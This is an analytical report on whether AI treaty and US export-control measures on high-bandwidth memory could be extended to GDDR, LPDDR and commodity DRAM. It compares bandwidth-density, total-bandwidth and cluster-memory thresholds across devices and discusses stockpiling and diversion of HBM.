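# Extending AI treaty controls on memory from HBM to GDDR, LPDDR and commodity DRAM

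## Kinds of memory, and why AI agreements would watch HBM

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of computers, phones and the processors that train and run AI systems. It holds the data a processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. Manufacturers sell DRAM in several forms, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which goes almost entirely into AI chips. Three companies make nearly all HBM. People who design international agreements on AI are interested in it because counting the output of a few factories would give inspectors a rough upper limit on how many advanced AI chips anyone can build.

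AI hardware also uses graphics memory (GDDR), the low-power memory found in phones (LPDDR) and the ordinary memory found in PCs and servers (DDR). These also go into billions of civilian devices. The drafters of an agreement would have to decide whether inspectors could monitor them too, and estimate how much inspectors would miss by monitoring only HBM.

### What memory does in an AI chip

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them, far more than fit on the processor, so they sit in DRAM close by. To run the model, the processor fetches weights, multiplies them with the input and writes the results back. Training moves more data to and from memory, because the processor must also store intermediate results and compute a correction to every weight.

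AI computation depends on the memory's capacity, which is the amount of data it can hold, and its bandwidth, which is the amount that can move between memory and processor each second. A 12-layer stack of HBM4, the generation that reached the market in 2026, holds 36 gigabytes (GB) and moves more than 2,800 GB per second, according to *High-bandwidth memory*, a product page from Micron, one of the three makers of HBM. A model with 36 billion weights of one byte each would exactly fill the stack. In the simplest design, the processor must read every weight once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Each reading takes about 13 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 78 tokens a second, however fast the processor can calculate. The same weights would fit in a large server module of DDR5, the current generation of DDR, but at about 74 GB per second the user would get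 about two tokens a second.

Processors have outpaced their memory for decades. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export policy, recounts that the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, and that it eventually prompted the chip designer AMD to do the work that led to HBM. AI chips still often sit idle while they wait for data.

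### Four kinds of DRAM

A memory device's bandwidth depends on how many data connections, or pins, it has and how fast each one runs. The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, provides for 2,048 pins at up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) in total. Makers already sell parts faster than the standard requires. Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 Gb/s per pin and can reach 13 Gb/s, for as much as 3.3 TB/s, according to TechRadar's *Samsung says it “took the leap” with HBM4*.

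The other kinds of memory have far fewer data pins than HBM. A GDDR7 chip in Micron's *GDDR7 product brief* has 32, though each runs at 32 Gb/s. The LPDDR5X packages in the catalog of Macnica, a Japanese electronics distributor, have 64 pins that run at up to 8.5 Gb/s each. A DDR5 module also has 64 data pins, and JEDEC's specifications for these modules now extend to 9.2 Gb/s per pin.

| Kind of DRAM | Bandwidth per device | Capacity per device | Attachment to the processor | Main civilian uses |
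|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 (one stack) | 2 to 3.3 TB/s | 24 to 36 GB; the standard allows 64 GB | Beside the processor in one package, over a silicon wiring layer | Few outside AI; scientific supercomputers |
| HBM3E (one stack) | over 1.2 TB/s | 24 or 36 GB | As HBM4 | As HBM4 |
| GDDR7 (one chip) | 128 GB/s; the standard allows 192 GB/s | 2 GB | Solder joints on the circuit board around the processor | Graphics cards, game consoles |
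| LPDDR5X (one package) | about 68 GB/s | 4 to 32 GB | Solder joints on the board, or small removable modules | Phones, laptops, cars |
| DDR5 (one module) | up to about 74 GB/s | tens of GB in PCs, over 100 GB in some servers | Sockets on the motherboard | PCs, servers |

The HBM3E figures come from Micron's *HBM3E product brief*, the GDDR7 maximum from JEDEC, and the figure for the largest LPDDR5X packages from a CDRinfo report on Micron's plans for 2026 flagship phones.

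HBM gets its speed from having many pins. Each is slower than a GDDR7 pin, but there are 64 times as many. A circuit board cannot carry that many fine wires, so manufacturers have to place HBM very close to the processor, on a slice of silicon that holds only wiring. GDDR7 uses a few very fast pins on an ordinary board and still performs respectably. Micron's *Graphics Memory* page gives 1.5 TB/s for a graphics card with a 384-bit connection, which means twelve chips of 2 GB each, or 24 GB in all. The whole memory of a top graphics card is therefore roughly equal to one small stack of HBM3E. An AI accelerator (a processor for AI calculations) carries several stacks. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 GB of HBM3E, or eight stacks of the larger size.

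### How a treaty would use memory

Most proposals for international agreements on AI rely on controlling hardware, because algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a complete draft agreement. The institute is a US nonprofit whose researchers expect that if companies use anything like present methods to build AI much smarter than people, it would lead to human extinction.

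Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban's threshold is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models in mid-2025; DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what owners do with them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, would have to be in a declared facility, as would any cluster whose total memory exceeds a set limit. The number 16 follows from the training limits. According to the draft, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

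The article on production starts monitoring new chips at fabrication and names HBM alongside logic chips (the processors). It mentions no other kind of memory, though it leaves the full list to an annex. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that "a good start might be to monitor HBM production", together with logic fabrication, packaging, assembly and key inputs such as the lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. They add that inspectors could tell an AI chip from a phone chip partly by its large HBM capacity.

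A count of HBM would compare the number of stacks that factories ship with the number in declared accelerators. Any missing stacks would be in warehouses, in scrap or in undeclared chips. *AI Chip Components*, a data set from the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison from outside the factories. Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced, multiplies by the memory in each, and subtracts the result from total HBM supply. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the supply remained unexplained, a jump consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of US export controls. The remainder also includes inventory, purchases by buyers Epoch does not track, and modeling error, so it suggests stockpiling but does not prove it.

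A treaty would need much more detailed accounting than that. Seventeen accelerators of H100 strength, enough to cross the draft's threshold, would hold 136 stacks if each had eight. A stack measures 11 by 11 millimeters, so all 136 would fit in an envelope. An estimate of world output can reveal a stockpile of millions of stacks, but finding a single hidden cluster would require serial numbers and a record of where each stack went.

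Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents because, among the metrics that bear on AI training, others such as HBM "matter less than the number of operations per second". That seems fair for their purpose, which is to make a forbidden training run impossibly slow on unmonitored hardware. Epoch AI emphasizes that inference (running a finished model) is often limited by memory bandwidth, not computing speed. The two views can both be right, since the draft restricts training and permits most inference. If the agreement needs to limit operations per second, HBM is a useful proxy because it is easy to count, but only while chips with many operations per second come with HBM.

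*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on the same supply chain. It sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the draft agreement, under three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the regime, and finding hidden facilities that already exist. For each task, it examines how small a violation could become before enforcement fails. Enforcement weakens first for hidden facilities, because satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws more than about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider control over new chips much more robust because production depends on so few firms: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced logic and for the packaging that joins logic to memory, ASML for lithography, and three makers of HBM. In the worst case,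 the parties could halt production altogether.

That confidence applies only to AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics processors and ordinary central processors, and leave to further research whether such chips could also be used to break an agreement. Consumer graphics cards use GDDR and central processors use DDR or LPDDR, so the scope of their analysis roughly matches the division between HBM and other memory.

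### Denying a rival, or verifying a partner

Governments already control HBM, though for another purpose. In December 2024 the United States restricted its sale to China to slow Chinese production of AI chips. This kind of control denies a component to a rival that has made no promises, admits no inspectors, and gains from every stack it can buy early, smuggle or make at home.

Verification requires a rival that has signed the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines it as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Under the agreement, inspectors can visit the rival's factories, count what they make and track it to its destination.

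China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is developing HBM that AI Frontiers places three to four years behind that of the established makers. AI Frontiers guesses that Chinese firms could produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, a figure it calls highly uncertain. Export controls are meant to keep China from obtaining such accelerators, so they become less effective as CXMT improves. Under a treaty that included China, CXMT's plant would be one more site to inspect, and its technical level would hardly matter so long as it declared its output.

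The United States could impose its export control with the help, willing or grudging, of a few allied governments. A verified agreement needs China to consent to foreign inspectors in its memory plants, and it presumably needs South Korea and the United States to accept inspectors whom China trusts. Export controls can make such an agreement easier to reach, however, because they concentrate AI computing in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart observe reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They also concede that if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very good security, it could regulate frontier AI at home and might not need an agreement, at least for a while. The 2025 draft combines verification with export controls, applying a presumption of approval to AI chip sales to parties and a presumption of denial to sales to everyone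 else.

### Four tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a production step that few actors control and others cannot easily avoid. Whether a kind of memory can serve as a treaty chokepoint depends on how many firms make it, whether inspectors can recognize it, how many buyers have a legitimate use for it, and whether chip designers can switch to something else.

The number of makers sets the size of the job, since each additional maker means more plants to watch and perhaps another government to persuade. In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, by the rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had held 64% a year earlier. Its loss was almost entirely Samsung's gain, and no fourth company won a share large enough for Counterpoint to list. AI Frontiers, which counts wafers, gives the three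 firms 97% of production. (Their share of DRAM as a whole is 87%.)

HBM is also easy to recognize. A maker fabricates three types of wafer for it: memory dies with tiny vertical connections through the silicon, thicker memory dies without them for the top of the stack, and logic dies for the bottom. Specialized equipment then stacks and joins the dies. A factory inspector would find both the wafers and the stacking line distinctive. The finished accelerator is recognizable too, because the stacks sit right beside the processor. Packaging may become harder to monitor, however. JEDEC has announced a variant, SPHBM4, that keeps HBM4's memory dies but uses a different base die, so that manufacturers can mount it on a standard organic substrate. The memory factories would look the same to an inspector, but more firms could do the final assembly.

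The more legitimate buyers a chip has, the more places there are to conceal a diverted shipment and the more companies controls would burden. The first product to use HBM, in 2015, was an AMD graphics processor mainly for video games, but that market has nearly disappeared. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used more than 90% of HBM output in 2025. The four big US designers used nearly all of it in the second half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By this measure, HBM is a better place to watch than the processors themselves, because the same four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, with the rest going to phones, PCs and networking equipment.

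Substitution is the least secure of the four. For now the evidence favors HBM. Every major maker of AI chips uses it, including Huawei, and according to AI Frontiers, a company stuck with an older generation makes an inferior product however fast its processor is. Chipmakers rely on HBM for its bandwidth. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack from Micron would take 22 GDDR7 chips, 41 of Macnica's LPDDR5X packages or 38 DDR5 modules. An accelerator needs several stacks' worth, and nobody can fit that many chips, packages or modules around a single processor.

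A chip designer does not have to match HBM's bandwidth, however. Some AI work needs less bandwidth than HBM supplies, and a processor with modest memory can still perform a great many operations per second, which is what the draft agreement limits. Such a chip would escape the HBM count, and it could often do without TSMC's advanced packaging too, which exists largely to join processors to HBM. Of the supply-chain concentrations that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, that would leave advanced logic and the machines that make it, and AI chips are a small share of advanced logic production.

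## The US control on HBM of December 2024

Before December 2024, US export controls on China covered AI processors and the machines that make advanced chips, but not the memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese designers such as Huawei could buy HBM from Samsung and combine it with processors made in China. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, imposed the first country-wide US limit on sales of AI memory. BIS needed a legal definition that covered HBM but not the billions of other DRAM chips in ordinary trade, and the drafters of a treaty would need one too.

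### The definition

The definition is entry 3A090.c in the US list of controlled goods. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 GB per second per square millimeter, where

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²).

For a bare stack, exporters calculate bandwidth density by dividing the stack's bandwidth by its area. If the stack is inside a package, they use the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the whole package. Any DRAM chip above 2 GB/s per mm² counts as HBM, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this threshold.

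The agency limited bandwidth density, meaning bandwidth per unit area, because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to evade. If the rule capped bandwidth at, say, 500 GB/s per device, a designer could use twice as many stacks of half the size at little extra cost. Halving a stack's area along with its bandwidth leaves its density unchanged, so a density limit would still cover the smaller stacks.

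The control, 3A090.c, does not cover a package containing both HBM and logic if its dominant function is processing. Limits on computing power then determine whether the package needs a license. HBM remains covered if it is attached to a logic chip that only controls the memory and drives its signals. The agency reasoned that its existing controls on finished chips adequately addressed the HBM inside them.

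Exporters need a license to send covered HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to sell it anywhere to a company headquartered in one. The Commerce Department presumes it will deny licenses for sales to those companies and approve them for sales to foreign firms operating in those countries. The rule also applies to the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the United States claims jurisdiction because both firms make their HBM with American equipment.

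The rule also sets a higher figure, 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter, as the ceiling for a license exception that lets companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries ship older HBM to packaging plants in China. The license requirement begins at 2 in the rule's text, although CSIS gives 3.3 as the point at which the country-wide control begins. A standard stack of HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, moves 256 GB/s and covers about 92 square millimeters, so its density of 2.8 falls between the two figures. A later version reached 307 GB/s at the same size, which puts it just over the ceiling.

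Under the exception, the buyer must be the designer of the finished chip, distributors are ineligible, and the stacks must go straight to the packaging plant. Unless a US or allied company runs the plant, the finished chips must return to the exporter, who compares the number of stacks in them with the number sent out. If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more to that customer or plant, and must report it to the agency if it cannot. A treaty would need similar accounting on a larger scale, with a tolerance below 1%. Of a shipment of 20,000 stacks, 200 could disappear without triggering the rule, and 136 are enough for a cluster above the threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

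Later revisions have left the definition unchanged. When BIS reprinted the entry in February 2025 to correct a licensing table, it kept the wording on HBM and the figure of 2. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, lists changes affecting remote computing, sales to five more countries and exports by chip foundries, but none to the HBM definition.

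BIS also uses HBM as a sign that a chip is meant for AI. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways some designers can overcome the presumption. Still, treating the absence of HBM as evidence that a chip isn't meant for AI gives designers a reason to leave HBM out, and it would do the same under a treaty.

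### Where other memory falls

Comparing the kinds of memory requires a bandwidth and a package area for each. For HBM3E, the table uses 1,180 GB/s, from a design guide by Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software. The other bandwidths are typical of current parts, and the areas are those of common packages, though package sizes vary between makers.

| Device | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Side of the line at 2 |
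|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,180 | 121 | 9.8 | Over |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Over, but eligible for the exception |
| GDDR7 chip, 32 pins at 32 Gb/s | 128 | 168 | 0.76 | Under |
| LPDDR5X package, 64 pins at 8.5 Gb/s | 68 | 174 | 0.39 | Under |
| DDR5 chip, 8 pins at 9.2 Gb/s | 9.2 | 99 | 0.09 | Under |

The threshold of 2 GB/s per mm² separates HBM from all other memory by a wide margin. Even a GDDR7 chip running at the JEDEC standard's maximum speed, 192 GB/s, would have a density of only about 1.1. To reach the threshold at its present size, the chip would need 336 GB/s, or 84 Gb/s on each of its 32 pins.

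Density measures how much bandwidth fits into the space beside a processor, not how much a device supplies. The first HBM stacks, in 2015, moved 128 GB/s, the same as the GDDR7 chip in the table, but covered only about 40 square millimeters. Their density was 3.2 GB/s per square millimeter, high enough for the rule to control them today. The twelve GDDR7 chips on a top graphics card together supply more bandwidth than a stack of HBM3E, yet each is far below the density threshold. A limit on each device's density therefore does not limit the total bandwidth a processor can have. When BIS eased its policy on selling some finished AI chips to China in January 2026, it used a different measure and required each chip's total DRAM bandwidth to be below 6,500 GB/s (BIS 2026).

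A treaty that kept the density measure would need to lower the threshold to about 0.6 to cover GDDR7, because the GDDR7 chips on many current graphics cards run at 28 Gb/s per pin and have a density of 0.67. That threshold would exclude DDR5, the LPDDR5X package in the table and, narrowly, the older GDDR6, whose fastest chips reach 0.57. It would cover the memory of every new high-end graphics card. Much of the world's graphics-card assembly takes place in China, so under the American rule card makers would need licenses to supply their own board factories there.

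A threshold as low as 0.6 would also be easier to avoid. HBM3E is almost five times over the present threshold, while the maker of a 28 Gb/s GDDR7 chip could get it below 0.6 by enlarging the package by about 12%. Shrinking a package could also push a product over the threshold. An LPDDR5X package with the bandwidth in the table but an area of 110 square millimeters would come to 0.62, and phone makers always want smaller parts.

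The threshold would have to be around 0.35 to cover the LPDDR5X in the table, and it would then also cover the memory in phones and laptops and most GDDR6. To cover DDR5, it would have to be below 0.09, which would include practically all the DRAM in current products.

### Stockpiling and diversion

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31. Grunewald and Akula report in AI Frontiers that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung that month. They also report that Huawei and Baidu had acquired another 6 million over the previous nine months, while US officials were signaling the controls. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. That is more than two and a half times the number that China's own HBM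 output could supply in 2026, according to an estimate in AI Frontiers. The purchase figures are unaudited, but they fit the jump in unexplained HBM supply that Epoch AI found for the same quarter.

The stockpile resulted from a short and mostly informal warning. A treaty would take longer to negotiate, its parties would know what was coming, and the count of new production would begin only when the treaty entered into force. Each party would have to declare the stacks it already held, and inspectors would have trouble checking the declaration because the stacks are tiny and emit nothing. If a party with 13 million stacks hid 1% of them, it would have enough for roughly 950 clusters just above the draft agreement's threshold.

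Ordinary DRAM would be even harder than HBM to count at the start of a treaty. Huawei's HBM purchases drew notice, and so would a government's purchase of millions of stacks. But phone makers, PC makers and distributors routinely hold large inventories of LPDDR5X and DDR5, and a treaty party could build a reserve within those inventories.

After the rule took effect, some traders exploited the exclusion for memory already joined to a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly shipped Samsung HBM to China attached to simple processors, too weak to fall under the limits on AI chips, so that buyers could recover the memory. AI Frontiers cites industry analysts who think this trade has been contained because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. The revenue figures are reasonable evidence that large shipments stopped but weak evidence about small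 ones, which matter more to a treaty that sets its threshold at 16 chips.

The agency's reasoning for the exclusion failed here because controls on finished chips cover the HBM inside them only if the chips are powerful enough to be controlled. A treaty could close the gap by counting the HBM stacks in every package, whatever its processor can do. For HBM this would be practical, since few products contain it. AI Frontiers recommends the more modest step of having the agency warn chipmakers and packaging firms to look out for orders that would leave the memory easy to remove.

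The same fix would not work for other memory, because most of it reaches users inside a phone, laptop or graphics card. If a treaty exempted installed memory, nearly all LPDDR5X would no longer be counted once a factory had assembled the phone, but without that exemption inspectors would have to account for phones.

### Why the agency could single out HBM

HBM is a separate product that few companies can use. In a paper on HBM2E, Micron explains that it ships tested stacks and that customers must hire assembly firms to package them with their own chips. Every stack therefore passes through a packaging plant after it leaves the memory factory. The license exception depends on this step, because its conditions cover who runs the plant and how many stacks leave it.

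GDDR7, LPDDR5X and DDR5 chips are also separate products, and governments could require export licenses for them in the same way. Unlike HBM, however, they don't need a specialized packaging step afterward. Any competent electronics factory can solder GDDR7 or LPDDR5X to a board, and a PC owner can install a DDR5 module by hand, so inspectors could not catch these chips by monitoring a small group of plants.

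The small number of buyers also made the rule easy to administer. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year under the exception. It recognized that some HBM goes into consumer electronics, and it issued a temporary general license, valid to the end of 2026, that lets companies based outside the embargoed countries keep using plants in China for such products. A license requirement for GDDR7 would affect the whole graphics-card industry, and one for DDR5 would affect everyone who builds computers.

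HBM's high cost also makes it easier to track. It costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, and CSIS cites an estimate that it accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Companies therefore have much more reason of their own to track HBM than individual DDR5 chips, and a treaty body could use their records.

China's dependence on imports also mattered, though only for export control. The control could slow Chinese chip production because China's AI chips relied on foreign HBM. China makes its own DDR5 and LPDDR5X, so banning sales of ordinary DRAM to China would accomplish less, and the United States has mostly tried to restrict the factories instead. Its rules limit what suppliers can send to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" DRAM. Since January 2025, that term has covered chips that store more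 than 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, have memory cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers, or contain more than 3,000 vertical connections per die. Because these criteria depend on how a chip is made rather than how fast it moves data, they can apply to ordinary DRAM as well as HBM.

BIS soon had to correct this definition. The December 2024 version used stricter figures, 0.288 gigabits and 0.0019 square micrometers, taken from an industry roadmap. Within six weeks BIS concluded that the roadmap described a theoretical chip, that real DRAM of the same generation was less dense, and that the rule was missing factories it was meant to cover.

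## US bandwidth limits on AI chips as a model for treaty thresholds

The US control on HBM applies to memory chips before they are attached to a processor. A government can also set a limit on the finished processor's total DRAM bandwidth, which is the amount of data per second it can exchange with its DRAM. This total includes every kind of DRAM, so a graphics card's GDDR7 counts in full.

BIS has set memory bandwidth limits on AI chips twice, in April 2025 and January 2026, both for sales to China. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead limits how much computing power and memory anyone can gather in one cluster outside declared facilities.

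### The H20 and the limit of April 2025

Until 2025, US limits on finished AI chips depended mainly on how fast a chip calculates. BIS measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for sale to China, and a slower chip can also need one if its performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

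Nvidia built the H20 to fit under those limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's, but its 96 GB of HBM3 moves 4.0 TB/s, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. *HBM per accelerator*, a compilation from chipmakers' data sheets, lists a lower bandwidth for the H100, 3.35 TB/s. Because inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the H20 was much better at it than its TPP suggested. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged BIS to stop the shipments and write a new rule for inference chips.

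On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two, according to the company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Officials cited the risk that buyers would put the chips in supercomputers. AMD's MI308 came under the same requirement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's alert *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* says the requirement also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in China. Three months later, the government said it would grant licenses for both chips.

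BIS imposed the requirement by letter to the companies, so no published rule gives the numbers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the limit on memory bandwidth was 1,400 GB/s, about a third of the H20's. It also reported that Nvidia was preparing a card for China, the RTX PRO 6000D, with GDDR7 memory and 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth.

The card is a reduced version of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. A teardown in Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* found 28 GDDR7 chips on a board with room for 32, giving 84 GB of memory and 448 data pins. Club386 gives the bandwidth as 1,570 GB/s, which would be over the limit and implies that each pin runs at 28 Gb/s. Nvidia runs the memory more slowly on the server version of the full card, which moves 1,597 GB/s over 512 pins, according to the data sheet *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*. At that speed, 448 pins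 would move 1,397 GB/s, close to what Reuters reported. The board could therefore fall on either side of the limit, depending on how fast Nvidia lets the memory run. An inspector would need to know whether an owner could raise the speed after delivery. A treaty could avoid the question by rating each device at the highest speed that its memory chips and processor support.

Chinese regulators soon barred companies from buying both the H20 and the RTX PRO 6000D (IFP, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, 2025). The limit has nonetheless kept shaping products. In September 2026, Nvidia listed the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card with 84 GB of GDDR7 and again 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth (Lilly, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, 2026). By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards for over $35 billion, according to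 Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026).

### The ceiling of January 2026

Until January 15, 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny a license to export any chip as fast as Nvidia's H200 to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS evidently set the limits just above a chip it meant to let through.

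A chip below both figures can receive lenient treatment, but it still needs a license, and the exporter must meet further conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of US shipments of the same product, measured in TPP. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before each shipment, though it may test a sample. A chip that reaches either figure faces a presumption of denial.

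A treaty that adopted the US figure of 6,500 GB/s as its threshold would exempt the H100, the chip Scher and colleagues use as their unit of measurement. The US figure of 1,400 GB/s would cover the H100 but also some gaming cards. Both figures are therefore poor candidates for a treaty threshold, but the definition behind them is more useful.

Under that definition, total DRAM bandwidth is the sum of all bandwidth between the processor and its DRAM, including DRAM outside the processor's package. BIS gives GDDR as an example of such memory, and LPDDR soldered to the board and DDR5 in sockets would also count. Replacing HBM with many cheaper chips would not help a designer avoid the limit unless total bandwidth fell. SRAM, the memory built into the processor itself, does not count, so controlling chips that keep a model's weights there depends on the limit on TPP.

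Memory that a processor reaches over a link to another machine is harder to classify. BIS lets exporters count its bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead of DRAM bandwidth, as long as they count all of it under one or the other. But the January rule only requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth, so in principle a designer could put some of the memory behind a fast link and bring the chip's total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s without slowing the chip much. The April 2025 requirement also covered combinations of memory and interconnect bandwidth, and a treaty could do the same by limiting their sum.

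The January rule also does not cover the capacity of memory outside the chip package. Exporters must report how much DRAM is inside the package, which would be zero for a card like the RTX PRO 6000D, although the card holds 84 GB. Capacity determines how large a model a chip can run on its own, so a treaty meant to cover inference would have to require reporting of all the memory.

### The covered chip cluster

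Limits on single chips do not stop anyone from buying more of them. Nvidia planned the B30A for China with half the parts of its flagship B300, at about half the price. IFP concluded that the halving would achieve little, because a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same computing speed and memory bandwidth. In IFP's view, performance per dollar and the number of chips the maker can produce are what matter.

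Scher and colleagues apply their limit to groups of chips. Their draft defines a covered chip cluster as one with more computing power than 16 H100s (about 253,000 TPP) or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s hold at 80 GB each. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the machines that hold them are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

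It takes five of Nvidia's current flagship chip, the B300, to cross either the computing limit or the memory limit, because each has nearly four times the TPP of an H100 and 288 GB of memory. A standard eight-chip server therefore needs a monitored facility on its own. But any device with more than 80 GB of memory for each H100's worth of computing power reaches the memory limit first.

### Six devices against the density, bandwidth and cluster limits

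The table applies the limits to six products. The phone has a 16 GB LPDDR5X package and a neural processor that performs about 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The console is Sony's PlayStation 5. The gaming card is Nvidia's RTX 5090, with memory figures from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Upgrades RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With Monstrous 72GB VRAM*. The desktop is Apple's 2025 Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra processor and 512 GB of unified memory, which its central and graphics processors share. The LPDDR accelerator is Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, an older card with four chips. The TPP figures for the phone and the Mac are rough estimates.

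| Device | Memory | Total DRAM bandwidth | TPP | Memory density above 2 GB/s per mm²? | Bandwidth above 1,400 GB/s? | Units to reach 1,280 GB | Units to match 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 16 GB LPDDR5X | 68 GB/s | 320 | No | No | 80 | about 790 |
| PlayStation 5 | 16 GB GDDR6 | 448 GB/s | 330 | No | No | 80 | about 770 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | 6,700 | No | Yes | 40 | 38 |
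| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB LPDDR5 | 819 GB/s | 900 | No | No | 3 | about 280 |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 128 GB LPDDR4X | 548 GB/s | 7,000 | No | No | 10 | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB HBM3E | 4,800 GB/s | 15,800 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 16 |

No device in the table reaches 6,500 GB/s, so the January ceiling would not distinguish between them. The density limit covers only the H200 and misses the Qualcomm card, which a company would buy only for AI. The 1,400 GB/s limit also misses that card, but it covers a product sold mainly for video games.

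Memory is the binding limit for every device except the RTX 5090, which reaches the memory and computing limits at nearly the same number of chips. For the H200, the memory limit lowers the threshold from 16 chips to 10. The effect is largest for the Mac Studio, since three of them reach the memory limit with about 1% of the computing power that the draft allows.

### Ordinary owners above a limit

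A treaty body that applied the memory limit literally would have to treat a phone shop with 80 handsets or a film studio with three large Macs as a suspicious cluster. Such cases would take up inspectors' time and make the regime look absurd. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by counting only AI chips. They expect inspectors to recognize an AI chip partly by its large HBM capacity, but that test fails for the Qualcomm card.

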